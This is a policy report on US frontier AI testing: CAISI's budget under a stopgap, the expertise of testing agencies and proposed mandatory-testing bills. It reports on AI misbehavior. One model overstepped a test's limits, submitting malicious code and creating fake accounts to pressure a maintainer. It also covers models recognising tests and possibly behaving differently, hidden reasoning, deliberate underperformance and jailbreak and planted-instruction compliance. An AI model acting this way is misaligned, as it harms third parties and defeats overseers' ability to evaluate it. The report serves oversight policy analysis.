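The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $3.8 million less than Trump requested. It would give NIST much more than he requested overall, but nearly all of the difference is for earmarked projects and help for manufacturers. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the cut to NIST's research programs at $119 million.

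The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST, with no separate amount for CAISI, and $414.2 million for BIS, up from $235 million in 2026. BIS runs the export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June, so the bill would increase funding for the government's power to restrict models by far more than CAISI's entire budget.

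The administration requested an extra $16 million for CAISI. The House Science Committee's paper puts the resulting budget at $27 million, while Gates and Szakal put it at $28 million. The difference probably comes from an adjustment of about $0.9 million to existing AI funding, which NIST's presentation seems to include in CAISI's increase. About $11 million of the new money would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and security threats. Another $5 million would pay for research on frontier models and for published evaluations of them. The administration sent Congress this request in April, two months before officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports.

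The increase would support 34 new positions in NIST's AI work, while NIST's funding for quantum research would fall by $28 million and its funding for biotechnology by $19 million, to $38 million. The biotechnology cut could affect AI testing directly, because CAISI is supposed to assess whether models help people make biological weapons and would have fewer biologists at NIST to consult.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the budget before the House Science Committee on 22 July. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that members questioned him about research cuts and that he said overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. But the administration and its critics both want CAISI's funding to rise. The budget would give the center two and a half times its current funding.

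Outside government, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, have also asked Congress to increase funding for both NIST and CAISI (ARI, 2026). In an April letter to the leading House appropriators, they argued that NIST's expertise in measurement makes it the right place to test AI, but they did not name an amount.

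The main disagreement is over whether CAISI can do well inside a shrinking NIST. Supporters of the administration's budget can argue that a small, well-funded center matters more for AI than general laboratory research, and that Congress shouldn't treat earmarks as science. Critics can reply that CAISI borrows specialists, buildings and administrative staff from the rest of the agency. Both arguments are plausible, but the critics have the better case if CAISI depends heavily on the laboratories, because $16 million is a small fraction of what those laboratories would lose.

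### The other testers' budgets

CAISI is the only part of the federal testing effort with a public budget line. Executive Order 14409 gave the main role to the National Security Agency (NSA), whose budget is classified. The government publishes total spending on intelligence, but not how much goes to the NSA or to its tests of AI models.

The Department of Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have the expertise to judge whether a model reveals anything useful about building a bomb. The Department of Homeland Security includes the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Neither department appears to publish how much it spends on testing frontier models. Their staff can do this work under broader appropriations for nuclear security or cyber defense, so the spending may be substantial without being listed separately.

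Outsiders can't add up what the government spends on AI testing because part of the budget is classified. Committee members with the right clearances can see that part, but a member deciding whether CAISI needs $10 million or $28 million can't publicly compare those figures with what the NSA spends on similar tests.

### Seventy-two days at last year's rate

Congress had not finished its regular appropriations when fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. It had instead passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that also extended the Defense Production Act. The Senate approved it 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

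The mechanics are in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A—Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), the committee's August text of the bill. Section 101 funds agencies at the rate in their 2026 appropriations, under the same conditions. Section 106 ends that funding on 11 December unless a full-year appropriation arrives first. The period from 1 October to 11 December is 72 days, so for CAISI the calculation is:

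$10 million × 72 ÷ 365 ≈ $1.97 million

The next table does the same for all of NIST's AI work and for the larger CAISI budget the administration wants. It also covers the 170 days to 19 March 2027, the end date in the House's latest proposal.

| Annual rate | 72 days, to 11 December | 170 days, to 19 March |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's 2026 ceiling, $10 million | $2.0 million | $4.7 million |
| NIST's 2026 floor for AI, $55 million | $10.8 million | $25.6 million |
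| CAISI's 2027 request, $27 million | $5.3 million | $12.6 million |

By 11 December, CAISI would have had about $3.4 million less than under the requested budget. This figure is an estimate because NIST can shift money within its research account and may have some left over from earlier years. But section 110 limits agencies to "the most limited funding action" that keeps existing work going. A manager who doesn't know the full-year budget is unlikely to hire 34 people based only on a budget request.

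Congress can write exceptions for programs that need more than last year's rate. The Senate Appropriations Committee staff's guide to the bill, *Division A*, lists many of them. In the Commerce Department, the Census Bureau can spend faster to prepare for the 2030 census, and the weather agency can keep its satellite launches on schedule. The guide lists no exception for NIST or CAISI.

### Is the testing ordered in June "new"?

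The stopgap also prevents agencies from starting new work. Under section 104, a civilian agency can't use the money to begin or resume any project or activity for which funds "were not available during fiscal year 2026." Section 102 is stricter for the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, and applies to items as small as a subprogram within a single line of the defense budget.

This restriction may not block the testing scheme in Executive Order 14409, even though Congress can't have had the scheme in mind when it passed NIST's 2026 appropriations. Trump signed the order five months later, in June 2026, but the restriction depends on whether money was available during the fiscal year, which ran until 30 September. GAO has generally read similar wording to allow an activity that the previous year's appropriation could lawfully have paid for, even if the agency had not yet done it.

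CAISI has the easiest case because it has tested models under agreements with developers since 2024, and the 2026 explanatory statement specifically mentions its testing. Evaluating a newly released model continues that work rather than starting a new program.

The NSA and its partners probably also pass. The White House said they had completed the testing framework by 3 August, within fiscal 2026, so they presumably paid staff to work on it from existing funds. If those funds could lawfully cover the work in August, they were available in the sense the stopgap requires. If the NSA wanted a large new testing facility that wasn't in its 2026 budget, it would normally have to wait for a full-year appropriation or a specific exception. One exception in the stopgap provides up to $2.85 billion for "National Security Systems," but that is procurement money, and the text doesn't mention testing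 private companies' models.

The Treasury's clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities is harder to judge from outside. If officials had started it by the end of September, or could have paid for it from the Treasury's general operating funds, they can argue that it isn't new. That argument is weaker for anything that needs its own contracts and computer systems, because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the project.

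The ban on new activities is unlikely to stop the testing that Trump ordered. The limit on the rate of spending matters more, because an agency may lawfully test twice as many models as it did last year but has to do so on last year's budget.

### After 11 December

By late November, few people expected Congress to finish the regular appropriations bills in time. In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) quotes Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, as expecting another stopgap until "sometime in February or March." The White House sent Congress a list of exceptions it wanted, and those Trapnell describes include missile defense and fighting wildfires, but not AI testing.

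On 8 December, three days before the deadline, House appropriators wanted a stopgap to 19 March, while Senate leaders wanted to combine a stopgap with a much larger package that included defense, farm and health legislation (Rosenberg, 2026, *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill*). The House bill has full-year funding for veterans, military construction and Congress, but not for the Commerce Department. If it passes, CAISI will probably be funded at its 2026 rate for nearly half the fiscal year. The Senate committee's staff describe the ban on new activities as a standard provision, so it will probably continue too.

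If neither plan passes, funding for much of the government will lapse at the end of 11 December. The Antideficiency Act would then bar most federal employees from working, even as volunteers. NIST avoided two partial lapses earlier in 2026 because it had its full-year appropriation, which it lacks this time. CAISI could continue only with leftover money or for work that met the narrow emergency exception. The NSA would have a much stronger claim to that exception because so much of its work protects lives.

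A lapse in appropriations would not delay any developer's release, because Executive Order 14409 has no provision for pausing its 30-day review while testers are furloughed. The lapse in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days, longer than the entire review period.

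## Does the government have the expertise to assess a frontier model?

The US government has people who can test for some of the dangers of a frontier model, but they are spread across several agencies, and the one that specializes in testing AI is tiny. CAISI knows how to run evaluations, the National Security Agency (NSA) knows how to break into computers, and the Energy Department's laboratories know how nuclear weapons work. These agencies probably could not keep up with every major release if each review took the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows.

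### What testers need

Testers need the version of the model that the developer plans to release, and preferably another version without safeguards. If a model does not write an exploit when asked, it may be unable to, or a filter may have stopped it. An attacker might get around the filter, as Amazon's researchers did with Claude Fable 5, so testers want to know what the model could do without the filter.

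Testing a model without its safeguards is dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, discovered that models had acted outside the limits of its hacking exercises. It had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with cyber safeguards off and internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure a maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed. A testing agency therefore also needs a sealed computing environment and people to watch the runs.

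Once they have access, testers need a threat model, a description of who might misuse the model, what they want to do, and where they would get stuck without help. This lets testers replace a question too vague to test, such as whether the model can help with biological weapons, with a specific one, such as whether it helps a biology graduate fix a failed laboratory procedure. They can then give related tasks to two groups, one with the model and one without AI. The difference between the groups' results is called uplift. CAISI is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift, according to NIST.

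The test tasks have to be hard, and most have to be secret because a model may have seen published questions during training. Testers also have to check how the model got its answers, since it may have found the solution online or exploited a flaw in the scoring.

They then need enough computing power to repeat the tasks many times. If each run of the British exercise is treated as an independent trial, 9 bad runs out of 43 are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even if all 43 had gone well, the testers could have ruled out only rates above about 7%, by a standard rule of thumb:

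Highest rate still plausible (at 95% confidence) ≈ 3 ÷ number of runs without a failure

Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. At an assumed $50 per run, that would cost $150,000 for one task on one version of the model.

Subject experts have to write many of the test tasks and grade the answers. A virologist can tell when a plausible protocol would never work, while a computer scientist probably can't. For nuclear weapons and some cyber operations, the experts also need security clearances, because the correct answers are secret. Clearances often take many months, so an agency can't clear a new expert during a 30-day review. They also generally go only to US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers.

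Finally, someone has to interpret the results. If a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, how worrying that is depends on what attackers can already do with other models and how fast defenders can fix the flaws. A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because testers new to a model usually know less than its developer about how to get the best results from it and may underestimate what it can do.

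### Assessing a training run

Testing a finished model reveals fairly little about how the developer trained it. To learn that, the government needs records or an inspection. Useful records would cover the training data, the computing power used, saved copies of the model from different stages, and any security incidents during training.

One reason to look at training is that it can affect whether a model's written reasoning is honest. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and testers read it for signs of bad intentions. If the developer penalized the model for writing down such intentions, it may have learned to leave them out while still acting on them. The finished model's reasoning would look equally reassuring either way, but an inspector could use the training records to judge whether it is likely to be honest.

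Inspectors could also check a developer's compute report against its data center records. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, a training run of 6 × 10^25 operations would take about 42 million chip-hours. If the records showed 69 million, enough for a run of 10^26 operations, inspectors would ask about the other 27 million. The developer might have used them for failed runs or another model, so the gap would not prove the report false.

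Testing before release also misses models that a company uses only internally. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien recommend including such models in the government's process. O'Brien points out that companies use their most capable models internally first, often long before the public can, and never release some of them.

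No federal agency is known to have assessed a frontier training run in this way. CAISI's agreements concern access to models. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, while in force, is the government's best existing tool for demanding the records.

### CAISI's leadership and staff

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, around the time of layoffs that affected 73 people at NIST, according to the Longterm Wiki. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reestablished the institute as CAISI, with more emphasis on helping American industry compete.

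Collin Burns became director of CAISI in April 2026 and left within days. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House had Burns removed after realizing that he had worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and then worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. Fall resigned after three months, and NIST's new director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Axios' *Scoop*, 20 July 2026). Commerce said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none in early November.

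In September, Trump ordered CAISI renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Trump's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

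ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes a similar but informal arrangement for CAISI officials. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, and outsiders will struggle to detect interference if CAISI doesn't publish its results.

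CAISI works under NIST's general research authority. According to its NIST web page, the center is responsible for making voluntary agreements with developers and leading "unclassified evaluations" of cyber, biological and chemical risks. It must also help write industry standards, study foreign models, and represent American interests abroad. Testing unreleased American models is therefore only part of its small staff's work.

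The Commerce Department does not appear to publish a headcount for CAISI, but the center's budget gives a rough limit. If an employee costs $250,000 a year including benefits and overhead, $10 million pays for 40 people, with nothing left for computing. The number could be higher if other parts of NIST lend staff.

### The NSA and the nuclear laboratories

The NSA has the main technical role in the cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. It employs many people who find and exploit software vulnerabilities and already have security clearances. Outsiders can't judge how well it tests AI models because the benchmarks and results are classified.

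The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal by Mingyan Liu, criticizes the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it. According to Rosen and O'Brien, however, the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency jointly lead the work on the tests and the threshold, and the NSA director then decides, after consulting other officials, which models are covered. On either reading, nobody outside the government could catch a mistake in the tests.

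The Energy Department's weapons laboratories have knowledge that no AI company can lawfully collect. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the agency that oversees them to test whether Claude reveals nuclear weapons information. The laboratories' experts may not be able to tell the company exactly what was wrong with an answer, because the explanation could itself be secret. Christopher Covino, one of the experts in Rosen and O'Brien's collection, thinks the department's other laboratories are well placed to test AI systems for power grids and similar infrastructure because they have test facilities and know the operators.

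In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up a task force with the Energy Department, the NSA and other agencies to combine this knowledge. In its current description of CAISI, NIST still includes coordination with these agencies but doesn't explain who would lead if a model were dangerous in several fields.

### Hiring and pay

Most federal employees cannot receive a salary above $197,200 in 2026, including the local cost adjustment. NIST has its own pay system with broader salary bands, but the same limit generally applies. With special approval, an agency can pay up to $253,100 for a critical job.

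Visa filings from early 2025 showed average base salaries of about $292,000 for technical staff at OpenAI and $388,000 at Anthropic. The Anthropic figure is almost twice the usual federal salary limit. The samples were small and left out shares, which can be worth more than the salary.

Conflict-of-interest law also restricts people who leave AI companies for the government. Federal employees generally can't work on matters that affect a company whose shares they own. A former OpenAI researcher with OpenAI shares would have to sell them, get a waiver, or stay out of evaluations of OpenAI's models, where their knowledge would be most useful. Burns's removal suggests that even past employment can be a political obstacle.

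Agencies have several ways around ordinary hiring:

- They can hire directly for some AI jobs, without the usual ranking of applicants.
- They can borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers for up to two years, usually with an option to extend to four. The lender can keep paying its normal salary and the agency can reimburse it. Companies can't lend staff under this law.
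- They can hire experts and consultants for temporary or occasional work.
- They can use the US Tech Force, a program that places technologists in government for about two years. Trump's June order expanded its cybersecurity hiring.

CAISI has also invited applications from guest researchers. These routes speed up hiring, but none lets the government match what a leading developer pays. They work best for people who want public service or access to classified work. There are many such people, but CAISI may have trouble recruiting them because it has had several leaders in one year.

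### The British institute

UK AISI calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research. In 2025 it had an annual budget of £66 million and more than 100 technical staff. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Up to $10 million | £66 million, or about $85 million |
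| Staff | No published count; its budget would cover about 40 | More than 100 technical staff |
| Usual top salary | $197,200 | £145,000, or about $190,000 |
| Power to compel access to a model | None | None |

Britain's institute pays its most senior researchers about as much as the American limit, judging by its 2025 job advertisements, so low pay does not fully explain CAISI's small size. The British government provided far more money and has supported its institute fairly steadily under two parties.

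The comparison somewhat understates American capacity because it leaves out the NSA and the nuclear laboratories. But UK AISI also gets outside help. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defense science agencies.

Even a large team depends on developers for access to their models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that after the incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and kept a later model, Mythos 5.1, out of UK pre-release testing. The company had good reason to be cautious, since the testers were partly at fault for the failed containment, but UK AISI had no power to require access. It did test the next version, Mythos 5.2, before release.

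### What CAISI has published

CAISI's recent public evaluations mostly cover Chinese models with downloadable weights, which it can test without the developer's consent. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When prompted with a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were about 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions an attacker had planted in their task.

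That evaluation helped buyers compare how securely the models behaved as supplied. It is much weaker evidence of what a determined attacker could do, since anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to comply with harmful requests.

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on a suite of benchmarks and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capabilities to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

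To compare models tested on different tasks, CAISI puts them on a single scale, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

Odds of the stronger model ÷ odds of the weaker model = 10^(difference in points ÷ 400)

If the weaker model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, its odds of solving any one of them are 1 to 1. A model 400 points above it would have odds of 10 to 1 and solve about 91% of the tasks, and a model 200 points above it would solve about 76%.

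This is a sensible way to track competition between developers, and CAISI publishes error bars. But an official cannot tell from a model's position on the scale whether releasing it is safe. NIST (2026) also cautions that the GLM-5.2 assessment measured resistance only to prompt-based jailbreaks, and that people who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards anyway.

The assessment is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. CAISI can therefore produce a serious 21-page evaluation in less than 30 days, at least when it can download the model and use it without restrictions. CAISI later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on ExploitBench, which tracks how far a model gets through the stages of developing an exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32%, higher than GLM-5.2.

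The Associated Press overstated the change when it reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list of the center's work includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, and guidance on responding to incidents during training and testing. But outsiders have little recent evidence about how CAISI assesses unreleased American models. Its predecessor and UK AISI published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, but those models are now very old.

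### When the model knows it is a test

An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends, often by giving it a chance to do something forbidden. UK AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, UK AI Security Institute, December 2026).

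This makes good behavior hard to interpret, because the model might behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. Suppose a model behaves well in all 100 runs of a test but suspects a test in 96 of them. Only the other four runs are direct evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and four clean runs can rule out only a misbehavior rate above about 53%, which is almost useless. The model may also have recognized the test in those four runs without writing it down. In its system card for the earlier Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that such awareness is "not always verbalized."

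A model can suspect a test and behave exactly as it would anyway, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 was pretending to be good. Anthropic has looked for signs of influence by examining the model's internal activity during its own audits. In 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice it made, according to cheema (2026) in the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic does little to estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

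Researchers can try to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity, then see whether it behaves worse. This requires people with the right expertise and much deeper access than sending prompts and reading answers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the British finding, concludes that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

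A model's ability to recognize that it is being tested is less of a problem for the cyber tests under Trump's order. A model that exploits a hard vulnerability has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test. But a model could deliberately do badly, so the NSA should be more suspicious of a surprisingly low score than of a high one.

### How many reviews at once?

Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, as the independent tester Artificial Analysis noted in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026). As an illustration, suppose that each had gone through a 30-day government review:

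4 models ÷ 49 days × 30 days per review ≈ 2.4 reviews at once

If three laboratories kept up that pace, testers would have about seven reviews in progress on average. Releases also tend to bunch together. If they arrived at random, testers would have ten or more in progress about one day in five.

The actual number would be lower, because not every model would meet the classified cyber threshold and developers could offer less than 30 days. Ten-day reviews would cut the average for three laboratories to 2.4, but would give testers only a third as much time. Theo Bearman, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, notes that outside evaluators working with AI companies have already struggled to reach firm conclusions because they had too little time.

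By the time of its first trends report, UK AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years, or about 1.3 a month, which gives a rough idea of what is realistic. Three laboratories releasing models as fast as Google did would produce them at about six times that rate. If each review occupied six people full time, seven simultaneous reviews would need 42 people, slightly more than CAISI's whole budget could pay for under the earlier assumption.

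Agencies could save effort by fully testing only the models that are a large advance and running a short set of checks on the rest. That is reasonable, but someone has to decide beforehand which models need full testing, and a small update can make a model much better at one dangerous task.

### Borrowing expertise

The Federation of American Scientists proposes having federally funded research and development centers check the government's assessments. Universities, nonprofits or companies run these centers under long-term government contracts. The federation's candidates include MITRE's national security center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Pentagon would designate qualified centers as assessors, and federal agencies would still make the final decisions.

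The centers have secure buildings, staff with security clearances and experience in cybersecurity. They can pay staff more than a federal agency can. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

The proposal concedes that another assessor adds time and cost, but argues that the centers' existing Pentagon contracts make this manageable. That is optimistic for a 30-day review. A contract makes it easier to order work, but the Pentagon still needs an appropriation to pay for it, and Congress usually limits how many staff-years it can buy from such centers. The centers also compete with other employers for AI researchers, so one with excellent cybersecurity engineers may have few people who know how to get the best performance from a new model.

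The centers would not be fully independent either, because they would get most of their income from the Pentagon. That could make them reluctant to tell it that its benchmarks are bad, but they would still be better placed to find mistakes than the officials who wrote the tests.

Bearman also suggests giving qualified private evaluators access to models, since government testers may not keep pace on their own. Private evaluators often know frontier models better than officials do, but the developer may set the terms of their work. When the nonprofit METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in 2026, the company could veto publication and redact any of the review's text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their own conclusions. They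 also describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal report. They expect different terms in future under a policy Anthropic announced later.

An evaluator that needs a company's permission for its next project has a reason to soften its findings, even if the company never asks it to. CAISI has the same incentive to a lesser degree. Public funding, a right to publish, and access that doesn't depend on how favorable the last report was would all help reduce that incentive.

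O'Brien's most practical suggestion is a reserve of outside experts who already have security clearances and can join the government in an emergency. It would avoid the wait for clearances and cost less than employing everyone full time. But most people with recent experience on frontier models work for a developer, so the government would need rules to keep them away from their employer's models and from its competitors' secrets.

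## What would a law on mandatory testing have to contain?

Hiring more government testers would not help if a developer declines to share its model. Only Congress can make testing mandatory for an ordinary American developer, and as of 8 December 2026 it had not done so. The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the Commerce Department halt a dangerous model but provides almost no money to pay people to judge which models are dangerous.

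### Nine parts

The weaknesses of existing law make a good checklist for a new one:

- A definition of who must comply. A developer can't apply the secret cyber threshold under Executive Order 14409 to its own model.
- A duty to test and report. Biden's 2023 order demanded only existing results, so a developer that had never tested for biological risks had nothing to report.
- Access to records and to the model. Without it, officials have only the developer's own account of its tests.
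- Power to delay or stop a release. Under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a developer can report an alarming result honestly and release the model the next day.
- Penalties that matter to a large company. The $10,000 fine in the same act would pay for three minutes of computing on the cluster in the earlier example.
- Court review. When OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at officials' request, it had no formal decision to challenge.
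- A named agency. Nobody is clearly in charge of a model that is dangerous in several fields, and a president can reorganize CAISI without asking Congress.
- Hiring authority. The usual federal salary limit is about half the average base salary for technical staff at Anthropic.
- Money. An agency with every other power on this list still can't test anything without an appropriation.

A law that makes developers wait for a test also needs to say what happens if the agency is late. Otherwise, an understaffed agency could hold up releases just by falling behind. Congress set such a rule for large mergers in 1976. The companies notify the government and normally wait 30 days, and if officials do nothing, the merger can go ahead. Officials can extend the wait by asking for more information, but to block the deal, they have to persuade a judge.

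### The proposals and their status

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that a House Democratic commission on AI considered the draft inadequate. On 23 July, the two sponsors and four colleagues turned one part of it into a bill, H.R.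 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act is the leading bill because it has three sponsors from each party and covers most of the nine parts. But LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. That month, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. The House does not appear to have voted on the FRONTIER Act since. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed both chambers by then expires. The U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, which would have put the office in the Commerce Department, expired this way at the end of the last Congress.

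The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, takes a voluntary approach. Its text dates from April, and it does not appear to have had a floor vote. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework of recommendations rather than a bill. It asked Congress to override state laws on AI development and to rely on existing agencies instead of creating a new AI regulator.

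Anthropic has also written a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. No member of Congress is known to have introduced it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after safety advocates attacked the draft, the company said it would revise it.

The table compares the four texts from members of Congress. The details of the June draft come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* by Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

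| Part | FRONTIER Act | June draft | Hawley-Blumenthal | Lieu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger companies | Mainly frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers, owners and modifiers of systems above 10^26 operations | Nobody |
| Duty | Safety plan, audits, incident reports within 72 hours | Safety plan, audits, incident reports within 15 days | Take part in government testing | None |
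| Access | Private auditors see records and systems; officials can get their reports | Private auditors see company materials | Government can demand code, data and weights | Voluntary |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, by emergency order | None listed | Only if the developer doesn't take part | None |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | Up to $1 million a day | At least $1 million a day | None |
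| Court review of a halt | Yes, once an order is final | Not applicable | No provision | Not applicable |
| Agency | New under secretary in Commerce | CAISI | Energy Department | CAISI |
| Hiring authority | None | Pay above the usual federal scale | None | Extends NIST's existing authority by two years |
| Money | Fee that covers registration only | $100 million a year authorized, plus fees | None | $10 million authorized for 2027 |

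Lieu's bill would give CAISI a statute of its own for six years. It would also bar any agency from regulating a company with information the company gave CAISI. Developers would probably share more as a result, but officials who learned about a serious danger could do little with the information except ask the developer to fix it.

### Who would do the testing

Of these proposals, only the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would require developers to let the government test their models. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a classified testing program. Developers would have to take part, and nobody could deploy a system above the threshold, including by publishing its weights, without complying.

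But a developer would comply with the bill just by taking part. It would not have to wait for the findings or act on them, so a company could lawfully release a model after learning that it helps people make biological weapons. The sponsors mainly wanted evidence for a later law. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, and the program would end after seven years. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) argues that demanding information under threat of penalties would nonetheless be regulation in practice, and predicts that this regulation would grow.

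The FRONTIER Act would require each of the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The organization would assess the developer's safety plan, monitoring and safeguards, including those for models used only internally, which the 2026 executive order does not cover. It would report to Commerce at least every six months. A developer that released models as often as Google did in the autumn of 2026 would release about 15 between reports.

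A verifier would have to report sooner, within seven days, if it decided that an earlier favorable finding no longer held. Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time. The bill does not require approval before release, and a developer could publish its own report on a new model on launch day. Officials could obtain a verifier's full report and supporting materials, but the bill gives them no right to test the model themselves and doesn't mention CAISI.

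The verifier would judge a model by whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a mass poisoning, so two competent verifiers could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

The definitions also have gaps. The bill counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the 10^26 threshold, which partly settles a question Biden's order left open. But Commerce could only raise the threshold, not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law wouldn't cover those models until Congress amended it.

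Only a developer that had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years would need a verifier. A startup that had spent $20 billion but not yet sold anything would not need one, however capable its model, nor would it need the annual audit, which applies to companies with revenue above $50 million.

### How the government could halt a model

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk." The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve help with a weapon, serious harmful acts by a model without human oversight, or a model escaping human control.

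The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding, with no advance notice if the danger was too urgent. Suppose a developer received one on 1 March:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The order takes effect |
| 11 March | Last day to ask the department for a hearing |
| 10 April | The Secretary's deadline for a ruling, if the developer asked on the last day |
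| 15 April | The provisional order expires, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 14 July | A final order issued on 15 April expires, unless the Secretary makes a new finding |

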